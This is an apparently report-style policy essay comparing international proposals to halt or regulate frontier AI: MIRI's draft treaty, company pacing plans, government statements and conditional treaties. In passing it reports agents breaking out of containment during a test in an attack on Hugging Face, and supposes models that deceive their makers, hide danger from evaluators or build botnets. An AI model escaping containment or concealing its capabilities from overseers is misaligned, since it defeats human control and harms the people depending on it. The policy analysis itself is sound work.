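Each government would first require domestic owners to report their clusters. Officials would compare the reports with sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from the companies that build servers. They could inspect suspected sites and pay owners to hand in their chips. To check on other countries, governments would rely more on satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would use interviews mainly as spot checks. Sales records would miss smuggled chips, and the drafters estimate that smugglers have probably already taken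 between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. The owners of smaller clusters, generally those under 1,000 chips, would have to move them into shared facilities but would keep ownership and remote access. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Tracking of new chips would start at the factory, and the Council could cap annual production to stop any country from stockpiling chips for a sudden breakout.

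The authorities would look for the largest clusters first. The table compares the drafters' timetable with the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, using the drafters' faster rate.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
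| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The legal text gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but the appendix's timetable allows two years for those with fewer than 100 chips. The timetable also leaves a gap for larger clusters. A hidden cluster of 900 chips could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks, but the authorities would have until day 100 to find it, so a government that planned to cheat would know when to do it. One such run would probably not be a catastrophe, because the drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect danger.

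### Limits on research

Because better methods would weaken the computation limits, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- large improvements in training general-purpose AI
- training methods that evade the limits or work outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted project as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled projects and would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

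Scher and colleagues argue that officials could enforce this because few people have the necessary skills. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the main chip and hardware companies. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

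The paper cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a legal precedent for banning publication. The Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private person produced it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Knowledge about AI would be harder to restrict than knowledge about nuclear weapons, because companies and universities around the world already share it. A ban on publishing it would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge in the United States, whose participation the agreement needs.

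The drafters would start with milder pressure. They argue that most researchers want a legal job, so a government could achieve a lot by cutting off funding and publication. It could also pay researchers to do other work. An international centre set up in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work in this way.

The draft restricts research into methods that "significantly" increase abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, so small improvements could add up to a large one without breaking the rules. A method that cuts the computation needed for training by 5% would probably be legal, but twenty such methods together would cut it by almost two thirds. The list of approved methods would prevent some of this, since developers couldn't use a new technique in runs above 10²² FLOP until officials had added it, but nobody would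 check smaller runs.

### How other drafts differ

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same computation thresholds and the same 16-chip rule. Its drafters admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The main difference is in who holds power. An International Superintelligence Agency would have a conference in which every member state has one vote, a 15-seat Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The design follows the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

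| | MIRI draft | Book website's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Report to the agency; 30 days without a reply counts as approval |
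| Restricted research on AI methods | Large improvements in general-purpose AI | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all research into AI other than machine learning |
| Amendments | Consensus of the Council | Acceptance by every member, or no objection within 90 days to a change that the Council recommends |

Under the book website's version, other countries could outvote China or the United States and send inspectors to a suspected site there. Smaller countries could also block amendments. This would make the treaty fairer and a cheating superpower easier to confront. It would also require the two governments with the most to lose to accept the judgement of a majority they don't control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the agency as suited to a world where many governments have already recognised the danger, and mentions a pact between the United States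 and China as an alternative. The MIRI draft develops that alternative, which would be easier for the two powers to sign but would bind them less firmly.

The idea of limiting computation by treaty predates both texts. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a much shorter treaty whose main provision was a global cap on the computation used to train an AI system. They left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. That year Miotti also co-wrote a proposal for a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI. A similar consortium appears in the MIRI draft as a possible condition for lifting the halt.

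### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to adopt the whole agreement. They sketch a route to it in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, with a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips.
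2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking chip use.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
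6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The last stage separates this plan from a permanent ban. The drafters want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and then build it.

Stages let governments start before they agree on everything, and arms control has often developed this way. But the plan has no dates and doesn't specify what would trigger each new stage. Companies could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages. The drafters warn that delay is dangerous, because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities. If somebody trained a dangerous model before the halt, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more intrusive checks.

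That last problem may be closer than the draft assumes. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that these could help much in building superintelligence. Current models already do some of their developers' research work, so negotiators would have to reassess that judgement and might decide that limits on training were no longer enough.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes careful accounting of the computation developers use, followed by hard caps on the computation used to train and run models, backed by strict legal liability. A single country could start much of this under its own law, whereas the MIRI plan begins with a declaration by two heads of state. But Aguirre's early steps would do less to reassure a rival government, which would still need a way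 to check them.

The conditions for ending the halt are among the least developed parts of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might require researchers to have a track record of several years in solving alignment problems, and wide agreement that the methods work. Leaders might also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The articles contain none of these conditions and have unlimited duration. In practice the Council would have to agree to relax the rules, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

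A shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, as some developers hope. The drafters reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They still prefer a long halt because a short one might end before anyone had a solution, and leaders could shorten a long one later.

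The treaty's limits would make a solution harder to demonstrate, because researchers would have to test it mostly on models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Success on those models would not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about stronger systems. Exemptions for safety work might help, but every exemption for a larger model would reintroduce some of the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

### What it would cost

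The drafters name five disadvantages:

- The world would give up useful abilities that more advanced AI would have had.
- Governments could abuse some of the new powers.
- The United States would lose its technological lead.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would bear costs.

The drafters don't quantify any of these. A large data centre can hold 100,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price. Its owner would keep the chips but could no longer use them to train a leading model, which may be why the company bought them. The drafters note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation, but they don't estimate how much it would have to pay.

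Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these measures. A reader who accepts that number hardly needs the missing estimates, because almost no economic loss would outweigh such a risk. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 would need them before deciding, and would also want to know how much a less restrictive agreement could achieve.

### Whether it would invite authoritarian abuse

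Many people who dislike the idea of a ban worry more about the powers it would create than about its cost. Governments would gather AI chips into facilities they supervise, examine private training runs and monitor researchers. A ruler could use the same powers to favour loyal companies or harass scientists who had done nothing dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan could be abused in this way.

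Their main reply is that carrying on as now would be worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some research. New powers could come with safeguards such as a narrow legal scope, transparency and joint control by several countries.

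The comparison is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, because its makers would gain enormous power if they could control it and would risk human extinction if they couldn't. The comparison is much less persuasive to people who doubt that superintelligence is near, since they would be accepting new surveillance as protection against something that may not arrive. Existing government surveillance is also as much a reason to worry as a reassurance, because it shows how such powers can grow.

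The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the agency monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who have worked on restricted topics, while the MIRI draft mentions only their employment. Under both drafts, only governments can start a dispute, so a researcher has no court in which to challenge a decision.

The MIRI draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any contract that would silence them and requires member states to offer them asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower counts as a violation of the agreement. But the Executive Council rules on violations by consensus, so if China imprisoned an engineer for revealing a secret data centre, it could veto a finding that it had violated the agreement.

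## The case for international regulation without a ban

MIRI's treaty would stop companies from training successors to today's leading models. Many people who take the danger seriously would instead let development continue, but only under binding conditions such as outside tests, incident reports and, if necessary, a slower pace. They expect such rules to preserve more of AI's benefits and to win more governments' consent. Regulators could also tighten the limits as they learned more about the danger.

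### Why let development continue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for AI's benefits partly from personal experience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That estimate is a guess, and his company sells AI, but the argument holds even if the benefits are much smaller. If general-purpose AI made even one important treatment available sooner, a halt lasting decades would lead to preventable deaths. The MIRI draft would still allow specialised work such as drug discovery, so the harm from a halt depends on how much medical progress needs more capable general models.

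Continued development might also make AI safer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. Pacing would let them try each safety method on a slightly stronger model before anyone built a much stronger one, while MIRI's halt would confine them to existing models and small new ones.

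Regulation without a ban works only if the danger grows gradually. If each generation of models is a little harder to control than the last, researchers will notice the danger in time to stop. Yudkowsky expects a sudden failure instead. No evidence settles the question, because nobody has built a superintelligent system.

Less demanding rules are also easier to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to adopt their whole treaty, and the British government has rejected a ban. Compulsory testing could take little from a country with no leading AI company and let a country with several keep its industry. The danger is that governments agree to the rules because they require so little change.

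Any limit that negotiators choose now will probably be wrong, since nobody knows how much computation or which ability makes a model dangerous. Regulators could start by requiring tests and reports, then impose stricter limits if the results were bad. But they could also relax the rules under pressure from industry, so a flexible system needs safeguards against that.

### What people in the companies propose

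On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they were not asking any company to slow down for now.

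Employees who disagree about when to slow down could all sign that request. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that the agreement was "striking" in an industry with "many bitter rivalries". The request makes practical sense, because a government is unlikely to slow its own companies unless it can check that others are doing the same. But the tools would not slow development until someone with authority decided to use them.

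Amodei went further six weeks later, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how agents could go beyond their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

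His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
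3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Embedded evaluators could see things that a test of a finished model would miss, such as a badly secured training run. As Amodei describes the job, they would have no power to stop that run, but they could tell the public or a regulator. The company would then decide what to do, unless a law required a particular response. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but either company could withdraw its promise.

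Competition law complicates the second step because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support". Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on binding ones. If one company broke a voluntary agreement to gain an advantage, the others could do little except speed up again.

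The third step is a change of emphasis for Amodei. According to The Decoder, an essay he published in June presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, separated from autocracies by supply chains and export controls. In September he accepted that pacing has to reach authoritarian governments too. He still insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Governments that intended to stay ahead of China would therefore be asking it to slow down. Chinese negotiators might accept if they feared losing control of AI more than falling behind.

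In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He thinks the danger from AI depends on choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Coxon and Marks both described companies that feel unable to slow down while their rivals continue, which is a good reason to rely more on requirements than on voluntary restraint.

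Altman and Amodei made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September with Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. Common standards would make it harder for a company to choose an easy test, and disclosure would help others avoid the same accident. Neither measure would require a company to stop training a model that failed a test.

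The briefing put the company heads' requests before the Security Council, the only UN body that could have made them binding on every member. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Council was therefore very unlikely to make the requests binding.

### What governments and campaigners propose

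Two days before the briefing, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released a joint statement with other leaders. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before they release a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
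- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

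Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the list's 22 names come from 20 countries and the European Commission, although some accounts mention 22 countries. The signatories include the leaders of Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which supports the claim that conditions attract a wider range of governments than a ban does. But they accepted no legal duty by signing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency or compulsory testing regime and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

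The tests would be less binding than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the word appears in a request to companies about their own protocols, which the companies can change. Only a government could make the tests compulsory in law. The proposed institution would also have limited authority. It would "convene states" when a model crossed a threshold, but the company could continue training if the states disagreed.

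Tests before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because the agents broke out during a test. A useful rule would have to cover how companies contain a model while developing and testing it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check that. The September statement asks only that evaluators have "sufficient access to assess risks", which a company could interpret much more narrowly.

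Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it belonged to the UN. Støre suggested that the G7 or the G20, which Britain will soon chair, could take it up, since both are more focused than the UN. A smaller group might agree sooner, but most of the world would have no say in its rules. The IAEA is also a mixed model for enforcement, because it can inspect sites and report violations to the Security Council but depends on the Council to impose sanctions.

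The signatories could do more than they promised. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the European Union already has legal powers over companies that sell AI there. If these governments required companies to pass a test for access to equipment or customers, companies elsewhere would have a strong reason to comply.

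The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an earlier campaign launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked for binding prohibitions on a narrower set of dangers. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support it. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would permit. For instance, a red line could forbid letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, without forbidding the AI itself. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the signatories, who included senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on them.

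The press release launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines says governments should back the prohibitions "with enforcement", and it cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Both show that states can agree to forbid something, but neither is an encouraging example of enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding, although a Council of Europe protocol binds the European states that have ratified it.

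Neither of the main agreements of September 2026 meets the campaign's deadline, because the 20-country statement creates no legal duties and the White House accord is voluntary. Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons for years, and in September ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on them to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute. Talks starting then could hardly produce a treaty by the end of December.

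### A treaty with a conditional pause

Statements like these leave the hard legal work undone, though some of the legal designs already exist. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that international efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed because of the company heads' warnings.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals that researchers had made since 2023 and then outlined a "conditional" treaty. It would work in four stages:

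1. A developer plans to use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Crossing that threshold triggers compulsory audits.
2. Government AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, test the model during development, at intervals that the institutes approve.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of human control, other malfunctions or deliberate misuse.
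4. If they find that it does, the state must make sure that the developer pauses.

Under the conditional treaty, the duty to accept audits depends on the amount of computation, while the duty to pause depends on a finding of danger. The MIRI draft would make crossing the upper threshold illegal even without such a finding. The conditional treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption that several other proposals give to an international research laboratory. They think the treaty could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

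The safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. Earlier treaty proposals put it anywhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. National and regional rules have been more lenient. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3 would face an audit at a threshold of 10²⁴ but not at the EU's 10²⁵.

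A low threshold would do less harm under regulation than under a ban, because developers could continue with a harmless model once it passed its audits. But dozens of models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and each would need repeated tests by people with rare skills. The number would grow every year unless the institutes raised the threshold, but better algorithms give them a reason to lower it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

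The outline combines three kinds of audit:

| Subject | What auditors examine | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities and behaviour, with access to some or all of its inner workings | Safety institutes or other public bodies |
| Security | Protection of code, model weights and training data against theft | Possibly accredited private auditors |
| Management | Risk procedures and whether staff put safety first | Possibly accredited private auditors |

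Other dangerous industries already have security and management audits. Inspectors check the cybersecurity of US nuclear power plants, for example, and the International Atomic Energy Agency interviews staff about their attitude to safety. Governments could introduce these audits for AI soon, without waiting for better science. The audits would also have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which was a failure of containment.

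Model audits are much less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and no evaluator can think of every way a model might cause harm. Luca Righetti, another researcher in the review, adds that a good score is hard to interpret. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can may still be of little use to a beginner. He suggests that regulators work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public to stop development. A randomised trial could compare how far non-experts got with and without the model's help.

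That suggestion assumes that a regulator has to prove danger. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to prove safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. They admit that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. A developer could instead present a safety case, a structured argument covering the hazards and the evidence that the risk stays below a limit.

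The treaty's strictness would probably depend on who bore the burden of proof. If regulators had to prove danger, most models would pass, because the tests are too weak to prove much. If developers had to prove safety to a high standard, no advanced model would pass at present, and the conditional treaty would work as a ban. Scholefield and colleagues don't fully settle who bears the burden. They write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only when an institute determines that it does. An institute that was unsure would have no clear instruction, and institutes may usually be unsure about the most advanced models.

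National governments would still be responsible for enforcement. If Canada's institute found that a half-trained Canadian model could plan and carry out serious cyberattacks, the Canadian government would have to make the company stop. If the government refused, other members could complain, but the outline contains no penalty for Canada. The problem would be worse if the institute were too lenient. Foreign evaluators may not get enough access to test a model developed in another country, so members would have to trust each other's results. An international inspectorate could reduce their suspicion, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest, but it would have no power to order a pause.

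Robert Trager and others propose putting pressure on governments through an international AI organisation that would certify states rather than companies. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a government that ignored a dangerous model could lose foreign customers for its whole AI industry. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. The pressure would depend on who joined, because a group that included the United States and China would control access to the most important products, while a group without them might mainly deprive its own citizens of those products.

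### A framework convention

A framework convention starts with broad obligations and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer this to a separate treaty for each problem, which could divide AI law among unconnected agreements. For example, governments could commit themselves early to preventing a loss of control over AI and negotiate limits on training when they knew more. States that disagreed about such limits could still join and accept the duties they supported.

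The weakness is that the second stage may never come. Villalobos and Maas warn that a convention on AI could be ineffective, "like many framework conventions before it". They recommend a hybrid that covers a wide range of issues but includes specific, enforceable duties wherever states already agree. They also advise negotiators to list the expected protocols at the start, with a timetable for each, and to set up the verification system and the responsible institution in the original text. Access to markets and a share in AI's benefits would encourage states to join.

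Incident reports and common tests seem the most likely subjects of early agreement, since company heads and 20 governments asked for both in September 2026. A duty to report serious accidents would reveal little to competitors if it exempted technical secrets, and the reports would give negotiators evidence for stricter protocols. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and governments may act only after concrete harm, so they also treat incident reporting as a way to build support for a treaty.

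Two environmental treaties that left binding limits to later protocols had different results. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not require countries to reduce the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts and restrictions on trade with non-members in 1987. The UN climate convention was agreed in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The ozone negotiators had an advantage because the chemicals came from a few large producers that could develop substitutes. Advanced AI also has few producers, but nothing can easily replace it, and governments expect it to affect their whole economies, as fossil fuels do.

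Even two years might be too long. Amodei's warning about destructive agents covers the six to 12 months after September 2026, and if negotiators started on a convention now, they would barely have a first draft by then. Supporters could reply that temporary measures, such as embedded evaluators and national testing laws, should fill the gap. A framework would then make the measures that had worked into lasting obligations, but it would offer little protection against a danger that arrived before the first protocol.

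In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature its framework convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the technology. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training AI models. The convention shows that states can agree on binding language about AI, though its subject threatened the leading companies much less than limits on training would.

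### The objection that the race would continue

Campaigners for a ban think most of these plans regulate the wrong stage. Alex Amadori of ControlAI wrote in response to Amodei's June essay that governments have to globally restrict the development of powerful AI, "not deployment". A dangerous system could escape or deceive its makers before release, in which case a rule about release would come too late.

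The objection is serious for the 20-country statement, which calls for tests before deployment and mentions no limit on development. It is weaker against Amodei's September plan, which would slow capability gains and put evaluators inside the training process. It is weakest against the conditional treaty, because institutes could test a model and order a pause during training. But even that treaty would let a developer continue until somebody found a danger, and Amadori's colleagues would reply that a sufficiently capable model could conceal the danger.

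Competition is another problem. If companies may go as fast as the rules allow, they will all try to reach the limit first and lobby for a looser interpretation of it. A ban with vague limits has the same weakness, but the temptation is greater when the next permitted step is worth billions. Limits on pace would therefore have to be specific and apply to every competitor at once. Amodei has so far only outlined such limits in his second step.

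The Future of Life Institute responded to the UN week with a mixture of approval and impatience. Its head, Aguirre, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to adopt four measures immediately:

- Licences that oblige companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release.
- Liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.
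- A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement.
- Exclusion from the national market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

These demands cover consequences in far more detail than the September statement does. They also have an advantage over a treaty, because one country could enact them alone, and exclusion from its market would affect foreign companies as well as its own. But a small country that shut out a leading AI company would lose more than the company would. A training run would also continue abroad if other governments did nothing.

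Aguirre's licences would require a guarantee of control, which no company could honestly give for a superintelligence today. Applied strictly, this requirement would in effect ban superintelligence, while a looser reading would make the licences resemble the safety cases that regulators already discuss.

His demand about recursive self-improvement is the one most likely to attract people on both sides. Amodei and the employees' letter both warn about the same process, and four days later the Future of Life Institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit its use immediately. The difficulty for a law is specifying how much of a developer's coding and experiments people must do or approve themselves. Inspectors would have to watch how a company does its research, since neither the finished model nor the amount of computation would show whether people had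 made the important decisions. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could do this, if the law let them report a violation to someone with the power to stop it.

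## The case against binding international rules

Bans and conditional pauses both require governments to accept legal duties, which the US government refuses to do. President Trump thinks international rules would give up enormous benefits to prevent an imaginary danger. Some people who take the danger more seriously still prefer promises from companies, because a company can revise a promise faster than governments can amend a treaty. Others fear superintelligence as much as the campaigners do, but expect a treaty to fail or to help the least careful countries.

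### Large benefits and an unproven danger

The US government opposed AI regulation by international bodies well before the alarm of 2026. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported this position when Xi was promoting a world AI organisation that could set rules. Trump stated it much more prominently at the UN on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). On 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but admitted that it had "some bad elements", as News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported.

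Growth is central to Trump's argument. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Much of that growth comes from AI that people already use, which a rule aimed only at superintelligence would not affect. But a limit on training computation such as MIRI's would also hold back ordinary models, and with them the medical advances that Amodei hopes for.

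A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, and that a treaty delayed it by ten years:

- 6 million deaths a year × 10 years = 60 million deaths.
- 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion people alive = about 0.7%.

The treaty would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, could easily believe that it would. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would have to reject the treaty even if it worked perfectly. The figure of one death in ten is only a guess, and counting future generations would favour the treaty.

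Trump also cites rivalry with China. The day before the UN speech, he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. But a lead helps a country only if it can control what it builds, so this argument also depends on the danger being small.

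His remark at the UN that "there is no global government" suggests a separate objection about sovereignty. Under a treaty, a council of states could restrict American companies, and American voters couldn't remove its members. The United States would be bound only if it consented, and it could later withdraw, as it has twice done from the Paris climate agreement under Trump. That addresses much of the sovereignty objection, but it also gives other governments a reason to doubt American commitments.

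The administration does accept some international cooperation on AI. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Trump objects to rules that would restrain American companies, but this kind of cooperation strengthens them.

Trump offered little evidence that the danger is imaginary. According to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, he said the warnings came from people who had earlier predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. That figure echoes a common misreading of a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The panel did not predict that everyone would die. Trump's comparison also overlooks that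 the people warning about AI include Hinton, who helped invent the technology, and Amodei, whose company sells it.

A more careful sceptic could say that precautions also kill people. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, which caused more air pollution. A treaty against AI could do similar harm if governments adopted it in a panic and couldn't easily repeal it.

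Several prominent computer scientists also think that people overstate the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed fears of extinction for years. He thinks today's language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build limits into whatever replaces them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new tools slowly, and that this would give people time to find and fix problems. They also warn that keeping AI in a few approved hands would concentrate power, and would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse.

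LeCun's first point is less reassuring if language models help their developers invent their replacement, and they already do some of the developers' research. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also does little to reduce the risk of recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside the AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated power is harder to answer, because MIRI's drafters admit that officials could abuse the powers in their treaty.

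Trump would rely on domestic law to deal with the "bad elements". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he told the UN the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Prosecutors usually act after somebody has broken a law, which may be adequate for fraud or hacking but would be too late if a company lost control of a superintelligence.

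### Whether promises from companies are enough

The Biden administration also began with voluntary safety commitments, which it obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 and eight more in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them an "important bridge to government action." Biden followed the commitments with an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

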